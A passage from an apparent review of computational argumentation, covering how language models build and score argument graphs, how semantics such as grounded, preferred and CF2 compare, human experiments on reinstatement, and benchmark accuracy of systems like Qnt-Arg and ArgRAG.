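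The language model wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as faulty, and for 6.2% of the correct graphs its answers varied between attempts. Some of the false alarms occurred because it treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. An ordinary program found every fault, raised no false alarms and took about a millisecond per graph, compared with nearly three seconds for the model. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running such a program first and using language models only for questions that no exact check can answer.

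Every fault in this experiment was one of form. A graph can be well formed even if it leaves out E or labels an attack as a support. Bąba and Chudziak point out that nobody checks the base scores or the direction of the relations in an ArgLLM's graph. Whether a graph matches the dispute is the kind of question they would leave to a language model or a person, and their experiment does not show how well either would answer it.

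### How reliable the base scores are

A graph with the right arguments and arrows can still have the wrong scores. In the drinking example, the supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, so raising the attacker's score by more than 0.15 reverses the verdict.

Zhou and colleagues compared four ways of scoring the arguments in an ArgLLM:

- **Direct prompting**, the original method, asks the model how compelling the argument is.
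- **Semantic entropy** has the model write ten versions, groups those that mean the same and lowers the score if they scatter across many groups.
- **Eccentricity** uses a second model to judge whether the ten versions imply one another, and lowers the score if they are far apart.
- **LUQ** is similar but also takes account of contradictions between the versions.

A later study tested Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini on the three sets of claims from the first ArgLLM study. It ran each model on each set in four settings, for 36 comparisons. Direct prompting gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of them, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ came first in ten. The gap was sometimes large. For GPT-4o mini on common misconceptions, with two layers of arguments and a starting score of 0.5 for the claim, accuracy was 76.4% with direct prompting and 61.8%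 with LUQ.

Simple prompting probably did well because it asks for the right thing, while the other methods measure whether a model repeats itself. A well-informed person asked ten times for an argument against a claim may give ten different good ones, whereas a model with a firm misconception may repeat the same bad one. Zhou and colleagues give a similar explanation: agreement in meaning is hard to measure across long, contentious texts. They also had to convert the other methods' results to a scale from 0 to 1, which they did by ranking the results and spacing them evenly. This can give a good argument a low score just because others ranked higher.

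But being the best of four methods does not make direct prompting's scores reliable. When the claim started at 0.5, so that only the arguments affected its final strength, direct prompting gave accuracies from 57% to 76%. On medical claims, Gemma 2's final strengths had Brier scores of about 0.30 and 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Direct prompting had the best Brier score in only 18 of the 36 comparisons, though an ArgLLM's strengths aren't meant to be probabilities. The models were small, and Zhou and colleagues ran each setting only once.

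The study also measured the scores indirectly, by whether the verdict on the claim was right. Ajjour and colleagues compared models' judgements of argument quality directly with human ratings, and GPT-4.1's best average F1 was only 0.477. Judging quality was the hardest skill for most of the larger models, and they were often hardly better at it than smaller ones. Mistral-22b showed a clear bias, answering "better" 89% of the time when asked whether one text was better or worse than another. Some of the disagreement with human raters may be legitimate, because how good an argument seems depends on the reader. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* tries to improve the scores by training a model to assign them.

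### Withheld and invented arguments

The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes, but people who care about a verdict may distort the graph deliberately. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) treats argument as a game in which each player decides which arguments to disclose before an algorithm computes the grounded extension. Rahwan and Larson ask when the game is strategy-proof, meaning that full and honest disclosure is each player's best strategy whatever the others do.

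*A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, a later paper by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives an example that fits the alcohol dispute if we leave out the genetic studies. Suppose a researcher wants A accepted and also knows G, that many self-described lifetime abstainers are former drinkers. Other people contribute B and C. G attacks C, C attacks B, and B attacks A. If the researcher discloses everything, the grounded extension is {B, G} and A is rejected. If the researcher withholds G, the grounded extension is {A, C} and A is accepted.

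Rahwan and colleagues prove that when each player wants one particular argument accepted, honesty is the best strategy, provided that none of a player's own arguments attacks the one they want accepted, directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. The chain from G to A has three attacks, so this condition fails. The players with a possible reason to hide something are therefore those who know of evidence against their own conclusion, which is the evidence other people need. Hiding it doesn't always help them. For example, if the researcher also had an unanswerable objection to B, A would be accepted with or without G.

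Rahwan and Larson's earlier result concerns players who want as many of their arguments accepted as possible, like politicians who lose face whenever one of their arguments fails. Honesty is the best strategy for these players if no player's arguments attack one another, either directly or through a chain with an odd number of attacks. Rahwan and Larson state that this condition is also necessary, but their proof uses only one example. In the alcohol chain, a researcher who holds A and G gets one argument accepted whether or not they disclose G, so hiding G gains them nothing.

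These results assume that somebody catches players who make up arguments, as a court punishes perjury. If players can also invent arguments, Rahwan and colleagues' guarantee also requires that no argument a player lacks would help defend the one they want accepted. This condition fails in the full alcohol graph, because E defends A against the genetic studies. Someone who wanted A accepted but had never heard of E would have a reason to make up something like it. Most real objections have some conceivable reply, so the guarantee will rarely apply, and a language model makes plausible replies very easy to produce.

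Scored graphs give less weight to poor arguments, but enough of them can still outweigh a strong one. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength 0.8. An opponent then adds distinct objections, each with a score of 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, *n* objections have a combined force of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.8 when *n* is 16, and the verdict changes to "false". Under quadratic energy, nine are enough. Neither number is large, since the AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made about 37 checkable claims per conversation.

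Han and colleagues describe a version of these graphs that also gives each arrow a weight from 0 to 1, so that a true but barely relevant objection counts for less. If the arrows from the weak objections had a weight of 0.5, the opponent would need 32 objections under DF-QuAD. Limiting the number of arguments would be more effective, but it would also exclude good arguments once the limit was reached. Zhou and colleagues mention a simpler form of manipulation, in which someone secretly replaces the scoring method with one that favours their side.

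### Marking what is uncertain

Researchers in formal argumentation have responded to the problem of omissions with incomplete argumentation frameworks, in which the modeller marks each argument and attack as certain or uncertain. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) defines a completion as an ordinary argumentation framework containing all the certain arguments, some selection of the uncertain elements, and the certain attacks between the included arguments. An argument is possibly accepted if some completion accepts it and necessarily accepted if every completion does.

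In the alcohol dispute, suppose A, B, C and D are certain, while E, G and the arrow from D to E are uncertain. The arrow makes a difference only if E is present, so there are six completions.

| | Without G | With G |
|---|---|---|
| E absent | {C, D}: A rejected | {B, D, G}: A rejected |
| E present, and D attacks it | {C}: A undecided | {B, G}: A rejected |
| E present, and D does not attack it | {A, C, E}: A accepted | {B, E, G}: A rejected |

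A is possibly but not necessarily accepted, and reporting that is more honest than reporting any one of the six verdicts. The table also shows that the first thing to investigate is whether G belongs in the graph. If it does, A is rejected whatever anyone learns about E. The verdict is then stable, meaning that settling the remaining uncertainties can't change it. If G does not belong, the questions about E still matter. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2024) applies these ideas to a police officer deciding whether someone is the victim of a scam. The officer needs to ask only about facts that could still change the conclusion.

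Unlike the "possible worlds" calculation in the constellations approach, this method uses no probabilities, so it treats remote and likely possibilities alike. No argument in the alcohol dispute appears in all six extensions, so none is necessarily accepted.

The method also takes more computation. The number of completions can double with each uncertain element, so 20 uncertain elements can produce over a million completions. Under grounded semantics, a computer can evaluate any single completion quickly, but deciding whether an argument is accepted in at least one completion is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is accepted in every completion is coNP-complete. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) studies how hard it is to find which uncertain elements still matter to whether a set of arguments is an extension. It establishes the exact complexity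 for all the common semantics except grounded.

A more serious limitation of incomplete frameworks is that somebody has to list the uncertain elements. A modeller who has never heard of E can't mark it as uncertain, so these frameworks help with doubts that people already have, but much less with arguments that nobody has thought of. Adding a possible unknown objection to every argument would cover such cases, but then no argument would ever be necessarily accepted.

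### A test that would settle the question

The argument-mining studies mostly score sentences and links, so they don't show how often a faulty graph produces the wrong verdict on a real dispute. To find out, researchers could choose about fifty disputes and prepare a fixed set of documents for each. Several teams of experts, with members from both sides, would independently build graphs from the documents. A language model would build several more. The researchers would then evaluate all the graphs under one semantics chosen in advance.

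If the expert teams usually reached the same verdict, and the language model agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, there would be much less reason to worry about faulty graphs. If the experts agreed with one another but not with the model, the problem would be the extraction, which better models might fix. If the expert teams often disagreed, better extraction would not help, because the verdict would depend on who built the graph.

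The teams might all omit the same argument, so the researchers should also show each finished graph to new experts on both sides, ask them for the strongest missing argument, and recompute the verdict with it included. They could offer some of these experts a bonus if the verdict favoured their side. If those experts changed the verdict much more often than the experts without a bonus did, the system would be unsafe to use where people have a stake in the result, even if it extracted arguments from documents well.

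## Is there a correct rule for evaluating the graph?

Even if every team of experts drew the same graph, they could reach different verdicts by choosing different semantics. *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with four arguments about where Alice is.

- **L1**: Alice said yesterday that she would be at the library today, so she is there now.
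- **L2**: John said that Alice fell ill this morning, so she cannot be there.
- **L3**: John is a notorious liar who makes up stories about his mother, Alice.
- **L4**: John is a notorious liar who makes up stories about his daughter, Alice.

L2 attacks L1, and L3 and L4 both attack L2. L3 and L4 also attack each other, because Alice cannot be both John's mother and his daughter. Grounded semantics leaves all four arguments undecided, whereas both preferred extensions, {L1, L3} and {L1, L4}, contain L1.

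The preferred verdict looks like common sense because both accounts make John a liar. However, L3 and L4 may both be false, which is a reason for caution. At least one of John's critics is wrong about the family, and if neither knows John, no argument against L2 remains.

### When the rules agree

Researchers often turn a set of extensions into a single verdict on each argument. They accept an argument if it is in every extension, reject it if every extension contains an attacker of it, and otherwise leave it undecided. By this standard, grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics always give the same verdicts on graphs without loops, because such graphs have only one extension. They can also give the same verdicts on a graph with a loop, such as the original alcohol graph, where C is accepted, B is rejected, and A, D and E are undecided under all four.

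Stable and preferred semantics agree especially often. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, prove that the two rules give the same extensions under each of several conditions. One is that the graph is finite, no argument attacks itself, and every loop includes at least one pair of arguments that attack each other. The alcohol graph meets this condition because its only loop is between D and E, which attack each other. The ring of three witnesses, each calling the next unreliable, does not meet it. There, the empty set is a preferred extension, but no stable extension exists.

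A graph can fail this condition and still give the same result under both rules. Suppose a fourth witness, whom nobody criticises, says that X is unreliable. X is then rejected, so Y is accepted and Z is rejected, and every rule gives this result despite the ring. Some of Zhang and Liu's other conditions cover graphs like this one. Simple conditions are useful because deciding whether the two rules give the same result on an arbitrary finite graph is Π₂ᴾ-complete, as hard as deciding whether an argument is in every preferred extension.

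Rings also led Baroni, Giacomin and Guida to design another rule, CF2. It first groups arguments that can reach each other by following the arrows. Starting with the groups that no other group attacks, it selects as many arguments from each as it can without a conflict. It then deletes whatever the selected arguments attack in later groups and continues. Unlike preferred semantics, CF2 does not require accepted arguments to answer every attack on them.

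Suppose John has three critics who attack one another in a ring, and each of them also attacks L2. CF2 gives three extensions, each containing one critic and L1. The table compares the verdicts on L1.

| Attackers of L2 | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Two critics who attack each other | undecided | accepted | accepted |
| Three critics in a ring | undecided | undecided | accepted |

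### How far apart the extensions are

When a rule gives several extensions, they may be nearly the same or have nothing in common. Fichte, Hecher and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, measure the distance between two extensions by counting the arguments that are in exactly one of them. The distance between the two preferred extensions of the alcohol graph, {C, D} and {A, C, E}, is 3.

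Their main example is a medical decision with three stable extensions: start treatment X, start treatment Y, or wait for more data. Each extension contains three arguments. The extensions for X and Y have no arguments in common, so the distance between them is 6. Each shares one argument with the extension for waiting, so its distance from that extension is 4. A doctor who favours X therefore has slightly more in common with one who wants to wait than with one who favours Y.

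Fichte and colleagues also measured distances between extensions in graphs of at most 1,000 arguments from the 2025 solver competition. Their program solved 145 of the 270 graphs under at least one semantics within the time limit. Under stable semantics, the two most distant extensions of a graph differed by a median of 93 arguments, and the two closest by a median of 2. Fichte and colleagues take large distances as a sign of deep disagreement and fragile conclusions.

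The count gives every argument equal weight, which can mislead. The two preferred extensions are at a distance of 2 in both the library example and the puzzle about whether Nixon was a pacifist. But both extensions in the library example support the conclusion that Alice is at the library, while the two in the Nixon puzzle differ on the question at issue. For a contested claim, whether the extensions differ on that claim matters more than how many other arguments they differ on.

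### Three ways to test a rule

In *On Validating Theories of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Prakken distinguishes three ways to argue that a semantics is a good account of how people should reason.

The first is to connect it to a more concrete theory of reasoning that researchers already have grounds to trust. Dung did this in 1995 by showing that several existing logics are special cases of his theory. Prakken thinks this is the best method, and that Dung's theory has passed the test to a very high degree. But the method is only as reliable as the concrete theory, and it gives little help in choosing among Dung's rules, because a modeller can apply any of them to a graph built with ASPIC+.

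Some proposals do badly when checked against systems like ASPIC+. One is to turn support between arguments into additional attacks. Cohen and colleagues compared three systems that do this with four kinds of support that occur in ASPIC+, and found only one full match. Prakken concludes that this treatment of support is still largely unvalidated. CF2 also does badly because, in systems like ASPIC+, it can accept some conclusions without accepting what strictly follows from them, which violates closure.

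The second method is to consult intuitions about examples, but it is hard to say whose intuitions should count. Logicians are biased by their years of work with the formal systems. Other people may misunderstand the pattern of reasoning, and teaching it to them passes on the logicians' bias. Prakken accepts careful use of this method for structured arguments but not for bare graphs, because someone must first translate the example into arrows and may do it badly. Intuitions about the library pattern conflict. The philosopher John Horty reported that when people heard an example in which two conflicting arguments supported the same conclusion, most were suspicious of the conclusion.

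The third method is to observe how people argue. Prakken thinks this can show whether a theory uses concepts that people find natural, but can't show on its own that the theory is correct. In a 2018 study, Polberg and Hunter asked people to identify which statements supported or attacked one another in two written dialogues, at least one of them about flu vaccination for hospital staff. They concluded that graphs need support relations as well as attacks, though they called the experiments exploratory.

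Prakken objects that the study compared only two options, graphs with support and graphs without it. ASPIC+ offers a third, which places support inside arguments, between premises and conclusions. The study could not test this option because it did not ask people about support within arguments. It also mixed complete arguments with bare claims such as "Hospital members do not need to receive flu shots."

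### Whether a defended argument fully recovers

Under Dung's rules, an argument whose only attacker is defeated is as acceptable as one with no attackers. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested whether people agree. They approached 20 people in offices, shopping malls and open spaces in Dubai. In one example, participants read that Mary does not limit her phone usage and so has a large phone bill. The objection was that she has a speech disorder and so does limit her usage, and the reply was that she is a singer and so has no speech disorder.

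People rated the first conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six examples, the average rating was 5.9 for the argument alone, 4.0 with the objection and 5.2 with the reply added. The reply restored 1.2 of the 1.9 points the objection had removed. Scored graphs can produce a similar pattern. If all three arguments have a base score of 0.6, DF-QuAD gives the first argument 0.60 alone, 0.24 with the objection and about 0.46 with the reply added.

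In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the test online with more people. The 103 who finished the first experiment gave the argument an average rating of 5.61 when it appeared alone and 5.21 after the objection and reply. Replying to an objection therefore probably does not fully restore an argument's rating, though the loss was smaller than in Dubai.

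The reason is less clear. Rahwan and colleagues, and later Prakken and de Winter, suggested that one objection makes people think of others, and Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues tested this. In a second experiment, people saw all three arguments at once, and their average rating of 5.12 was no higher than in the first. In a third, people first read general rules, such as "a car will halt if its battery is not working". Their ratings were higher both before the objection and after the reply, but ratings after the reply were still lower than those before the objection.

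People may also have seen different arrows from the ones the researchers intended. Cramer and Guillaume (2018), in *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, showed the Dubai examples to 27 students and 14 experts in formal argumentation. Students judged the attacks intended as one-way to be one-way only 17% of the time, and experts 44% of the time. They mostly judged the attacks to be mutual. If the objection and the reply attack each other, Dung's rules don't fully restore the first argument either, so the lower ratings would be consistent with the theory.

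### Which rule best predicts people's verdicts

In a second study, Rahwan and colleagues compared single replies with pairs of replies that contradict each other, as in the library example. In one case, someone objects that Cody is a bird, and the two replies are that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. Each of the 47 participants saw only one type of reply. The contradictory pairs restored confidence about as well as single replies did, which fits preferred semantics better than grounded semantics. But with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

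Cramer and Guillaume tested 130 students with arguments whose arrows they had checked beforehand. Each student marked every argument "accept", "reject" or "undecided", discussed the answers in a group of three to five, and then answered again alone. When two replies contradicted each other, the students' final answers on the disputed arguments strongly favoured preferred semantics and CF2, which make the same prediction there.

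| Subject of the arguments | Match preferred and CF2 | Match grounded |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific publications | 100% | 0% |
| Precision of a calculation tool | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| News reports | 67.5% | 27.5% |

The content of the arguments may have influenced these figures. The scientific question was whether amylase is an enzyme, which it is, so some students may have relied on what they already knew despite instructions not to. One news item claimed that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and the researchers suspect that students rejected it as implausible. But knowledge of biology cannot explain the result for the calculation tool.

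The evidence for CF2 over preferred semantics is much weaker. It comes from one set of arguments with a ring, which 25 students judged in five groups. Guillaume and colleagues, who analysed the same 130 students in more detail, report 50 answers on the two arguments where the rules disagree. Before the discussion, 20 matched CF2 and 11 matched preferred semantics. Afterwards, 28 matched CF2 and 6 matched preferred semantics. But students who have just agreed on a group answer are likely to repeat it, so the 50 final answers may contain little more information than five would.

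The students had also drawn the attacks before judging the arguments. After discussion, they drew about 80% of the arrows that the researchers expected. CF2 predicted 72.4% of their final verdicts when Guillaume and colleagues applied it to the intended graph, but only 63.6% when applied to each student's own drawing. The students apparently did not work out their verdicts from the graphs they had drawn. Everyone had to draw, so the study cannot show whether drawing changed anyone's answers.

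A later experiment used more complicated graphs. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, asked 61 students to imagine searching for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. One islander might say that another is untrustworthy and that there is treasure behind the bridge. The students saw 60 arguments in total, together with the 12 graphs that contained them. This time CF2 predicted 75.5% of the final answers, grounded semantics 75.0% and preferred semantics 68.4%.

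Grounded semantics may have done so well because it leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" whenever there was any doubt would match it closely, even without following its logic. Cramer and Guillaume set aside 12 students whose answers were often inconsistent, and found that 22 of the other 49 followed this cautious strategy. Among the remaining 27, CF2 predicted 79.8% of the answers, preferred semantics 73.7% and grounded semantics 73.1%. Grounded semantics was bound to look worse in this group because the researchers had removed the students who agreed with it, so the comparison between CF2 and preferred semantics is fairer.

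CF2 did badly on one graph, which contained a ring of six arguments. *SCF2* (2019) introduced a variant designed to correct this. The variant matched the island answers better than CF2 or grounded semantics did, but the difference was not significant. Because those answers had prompted the new design, testing it properly would require a new experiment.

*Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, an earlier study of structured arguments by Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, found that people's judgments matched the formal verdicts in most cases. Together, the experiments suggest that people use attacks and replies roughly as the theory predicts, but the results don't identify one rule that everyone follows.

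### Choosing by principles

Another approach is to state general requirements and see which rules meet them. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Reinstatement in Argumentation*, proposes that any treatment of defended arguments must at least count an argument as in exactly when all its attackers are out, and as out exactly when at least one attacker is in. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all meet both conditions, so we can't choose between the three using these conditions alone.

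CF2 fails them. In the ring of witnesses, one CF2 extension is {X}. X attacks Y, so Y is out. Y is Z's only attacker, so Z should be in, but CF2 leaves it out. Stable semantics fails a different requirement, directionality, under which an argument's status should depend only on the arguments that can reach it along the arrows. For example, adding the unrelated ring of witnesses to the alcohol graph leaves no stable extensions. Grounded and preferred semantics satisfy both requirements, so the choice between them remains open.

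Researchers have proposed many more principles for gradual semantics. The table applies the main ones to DF-QuAD and the quadratic energy model in graphs without loops.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the arrows and scores matter, not the wording | yes | yes |
| Only arguments with a path to an argument can affect its strength | yes | yes |
| An argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score | yes | yes |
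| An argument with a strength of 0 has no effect | yes | yes |
| Strengthening an attacker never helps its target, and strengthening a supporter never harms it | yes | yes |
| Adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength changes nothing | no | yes |
| An extra attacker always weakens an argument whose strength is above 0 | no | yes, if its base score is below 1 |
| Without supporters, an argument is stronger unattacked than attacked, even if its attackers have attackers | no | yes, if base scores are above 0 |

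In the drinking example, adding another supporter and another attacker lowers the claim's strength from 0.575 to 0.5375 under DF-QuAD, even though the new arguments are equally strong, at 0.5 each. Under quadratic energy, the claim's strength stays at 0.511.

The last principle in the table is void precedence. Suppose C attacks B, B attacks A, and all three have a base score of 1. DF-QuAD reduces B to 0 and leaves A at 1, as if nobody had attacked it. Quadratic energy reduces B to 0.5 and A to 0.8. Some researchers cite the Dubai experiment in support of this principle or the related idea that fewer attackers are better. But the experiment compared an argument with the same argument after an objection and a reply, whereas void precedence also compares different arguments. Under void precedence, an untested guess would count as stronger than a well-tested theory with the same base score, merely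 because someone had objected to the theory.

The only defence of void precedence that Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues could find that did not rely on experiments was that it is "natural". A better defence would have to explain what strength means. In *An abstract and structured account of dialectical argument strength*, Prakken (2024) proposes that an argument's dialectical strength depends on how many ways people could still successfully attack it if the dispute continued. On this account, most principles for argument strength in the literature fail.

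Void precedence could fail in the following case. Suppose one argument relies on three doubtful premises that nobody has yet questioned, and another relies on a single doubtful premise that someone has questioned, but a mathematical proof has answered the objection. The first argument has no attackers but can still be attacked in three ways, whereas no successful attack on the second remains possible, even though it has an attacker.

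Prakken distinguishes dialectical strength from logical strength (roughly, how well an argument's premises support its conclusion) and rhetorical strength (roughly, how persuasive it is). A principle may be right for one kind of strength but wrong for another. ArgLLM scores seem to mix these kinds, because they come from a prompt about how "compelling" an argument is. A developer who hasn't decided which kind the scores represent has little basis for choosing between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy by the principles each satisfies.

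### From how people argue to how they should

Suppose better experiments showed that nearly everyone accepts L1 in the library example. Unless people are good at this task, that would not show that grounded semantics is wrong to leave L1 undecided. People make many mistakes about probability, as Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out, and few researchers take this as a reason to abandon probability theory. The evidence so far gives limited reason to assume that people are good at the task, since students changed many of their answers after discussion and the island students used incompatible strategies.

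The opposite inference, that the rule is right because people reason this way, has similar problems. Whether it is reasonable to accept L1 depends on how likely John's critics are to be right. L3 and L4 cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities. If each has a probability of 0.45, the probability that John is a liar is at least 0.9, and it makes sense to disregard the report of illness. If each has a probability of 0.1 and there is no other reason to distrust John, the probability that he is a liar is only 0.2. Preferred semantics accepts L1 in both cases and grounded semantics in neither, because the graph is the same. The popular answer may be right for the examples researchers chose and wrong for others with the same arrows.

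Data on human judgments are more directly relevant to persuasion. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may do better not to mention an objection, even one they can answer, because people's confidence in the original claim doesn't fully recover. This is plausible advice for winning an argument, but a system meant to help people judge a contested claim should raise the objection, because they need to know about it.

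Psychology still matters to the design of such systems. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* argues that AI can't interact meaningfully with humans unless it takes account of how they argue. That is a good reason to use familiar concepts and to find out where people will misread a graph, but it doesn't require a system to copy the verdicts people would reach without it.

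### What would settle the choice

Preferred semantics can accept claims that grounded semantics leaves undecided. For factual claims, the choice between the two depends on how often these extra claims are true. Researchers could measure this by collecting disputes that evidence has since resolved, having people who don't know the outcome build the graphs, and counting how many of the extra claims were true.

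The share of the extra claims that must be true to justify accepting them depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as leaving a true one undecided, preferred semantics is the better choice only if more than 80% of the extra claims are true. If the two mistakes are equally bad, more than half is enough. A drug regulator and a historian could therefore look at the same results and reasonably choose different rules. Researchers could test CF2 against preferred semantics in the same way, using disputes that contain rings.

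No such test is possible for disputes about values, because there is no later outcome to compare with the verdict. The people involved could instead agree on a rule before they see its verdict on their graph, much as a committee decides in advance whether a motion needs a simple majority or two thirds. For a small graph, a system can also compute the verdict under every rule almost instantly and show the user when the verdict depends on the rule.

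## Does formal evaluation make verdicts more accurate?

Choosing between two rules by how often their verdicts are true assumes that computing a verdict is worthwhile, but a user could simply ask a language model whether the claim is true. In the first ArgLLM experiments, the arguments added almost nothing to the accuracy of the model's own rating of the claim. Later experiments use newer models and better-designed graphs, and some compare the result with stronger alternatives.

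### A comparison on six sets of debates

Han and colleagues, who built the fact-checking system Qlt-Arg, also designed Qnt-Arg, a system for debates. It starts from a transcript and a claim about the outcome, such as that the affirmative side wins. For each speaker, a language model writes one argument for or against the claim from that speaker's point of view. It then writes a second layer of arguments, one supporting and one attacking per speaker, each aimed at an argument in the first layer. The model scores how valid each argument is and, separately, how well it supports or attacks its target. The claim's base score comes from Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that scores a fixed list of possible answers instead of writing text. DF-QuAD then combines these scores into a final score for the claim.

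The test used 2,186 claims from six collections of debates and discussions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments, with its step-by-step thinking mode switched off.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| Count of speakers' arguments for and against | 71.82% |
| DeepSeek, given the text of Qnt-Arg's arguments | 73.92% |
| DeepSeek, asked directly | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, given Qnt-Arg's whole graph and scores | 75.07% |
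| DeepSeek, chain of thought | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider, asked directly | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

ArgLLM did worst (65.69% with one layer), partly because its claims started at a neutral 0.5. But Qnt-Arg scored 72.37% with the same neutral start and only one score per argument. Writing arguments from the speakers' points of view therefore seems to account for the difference between the two.

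Qnt-Arg and the DeepSeek judge that saw the whole graph had the same arguments, arrows and scores, including Perplexity Decider's score for the claim. Qnt-Arg was right 3.3 percentage points more often, which is the most direct evidence that computing a verdict can be more accurate than leaving it to a language model. But the judge was weak, and would have been right more often if it had ignored the graph and repeated Perplexity Decider's answer. Combining many scores takes arithmetic, which a model does poorly when it answers without working through the steps. A model that reasons first might match Qnt-Arg.

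Qnt-Arg scored 1.4 points higher than Perplexity Decider alone, a difference of about 31 claims. Of these, 22 came from US Supreme Court cases, where the claim was that the petitioner won. On the Supreme Court cases, the majority of five DeepSeek answers without a graph scored 83.6%, against 81.0% for Qnt-Arg. The 78.41% is also the best result from several configurations that Han and colleagues tried on the same claims, and choosing the best result this way tends to overstate a method's accuracy.

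The graph helped most when Perplexity Decider was unsure. When Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones. A system could therefore skip the graph when a model is confident, though that would be risky for claims on which models are confidently wrong.

### Winning a debate and being right

None of the six collections records whether a disputed claim was true. Four of them, which contain a little over half the claims, record who won a debate or whether somebody changed their mind. The other two record Supreme Court decisions and Wikipedia editors' decisions about whether to delete an article.

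One of the debates was about whether competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs. The side in favour gained 19 percentage points of audience support, while the other side lost 4. Perplexity Decider gave a score of only 0.385 to the claim that the side in favour had won. Qnt-Arg raised the score to 0.526, which made the verdict correct. Without two arguments in the second layer, the score would have been 0.492 and the verdict wrong. Those arguments gave reasons to doubt that the opponents' emotional anecdotes proved their point or would convert undecided voters.

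Predicting an audience's response is a reasonable test of whether a system follows a debate, but the test also rewards a system for predicting that a misleading speech will succeed. A rule that does well on these collections might do worse at determining whether the drugs are dangerous, and the results don't show whether it does.

### Fact-checking with retrieved passages

Fact-checking datasets do record whether claims are true, at least in fact-checkers' judgment, and the algorithm did worse on them. The table gives accuracy with ten retrieved passages per question. Jev is another decision model.

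| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without passages | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek with passages | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| Jev with passages | 76.27% | 80.00% | 86.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| ArgRAG with weighted arrows | 69.18% | 68.84% | 81.00% |
| Qnt-Arg, adapted to passages | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |

ArgRAG, which computes its verdict from a graph of passages, scored between 3.5 and 15.7 points below DeepSeek given the same passages. On AVeriTeC it did worse than DeepSeek with no passages. Its uniform base scores explain part of the gap, since accuracy rose when Han and colleagues used a model's scores instead. The labels may also lose information, because a passage that supports only half of a claim gets the same label as one that supports all of it, whereas a language model given both can distinguish them.

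Qlt-Arg, in which DeepSeek gives the final answer, did about as well as plain retrieval, and its grounded extension usually excluded nothing. Han and colleagues argue that the formal step matters more when the extension excludes some passages. On CONFACT, Qlt-Arg beat Jev by 8.54 points in those cases and by 2.47 points in the rest, but this comparison mixes the effect of the formal step with the difference between DeepSeek and Jev. The accuracy figures imply that, in the roughly 160 cases with exclusions, Qlt-Arg got only about one more question right than DeepSeek did with the same passages. The gain was about five questions out of 36 on AVeriTeC and about two out of 13 on DeepFact-Bench. These numbers are too small to show whether the formal step helps when sources conflict.

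### Training the scorer through the rule

Most of these systems use whatever scores a language model gives when prompted. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes how to train a model to give scores that lead to the right verdict. The claim always starts with a strength of 0.5, and any number of arguments can support or attack it directly. The verdict is "false" if the final strength is at most 1/3, "true" if it is at least 2/3, and "uncertain" in between, an option that an ArgLLM lacks.

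Suppose a training claim is labelled "uncertain", which corresponds to a strength of 0.5, and the scorer gives its one supporter 0.9 and its one attacker 0.3. DF-QuAD computes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is 0.3 too high. The training procedure works backwards through the formula to find how each score affected the error, then slightly lowers the supporter's score and raises the attacker's. It adjusts both because the label does not show which score was wrong.

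The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. One test set had 750 claims, split equally among true, false and uncertain. The other had 1,746 claims from AVeriTeC, most of them false, so the researchers calculated accuracy separately for each verdict and averaged the three results. Always giving the same verdict would score 0.333 on that measure.

| Method | 750 claims | AVeriTeC |
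|---|---|---|
| Qwen asked directly | 0.635 | 0.454 |
| Qwen fine-tuned on the labels | 0.659 | 0.446 |
| Qwen trained on the labels by reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Arguments with Qwen's own scores | 0.585 | 0.406 |
| Arguments with the trained scorer that did best in validation | 0.677 | 0.460 |
| Arguments with the trained scorer that did best on AVeriTeC | 0.590 | 0.471 |

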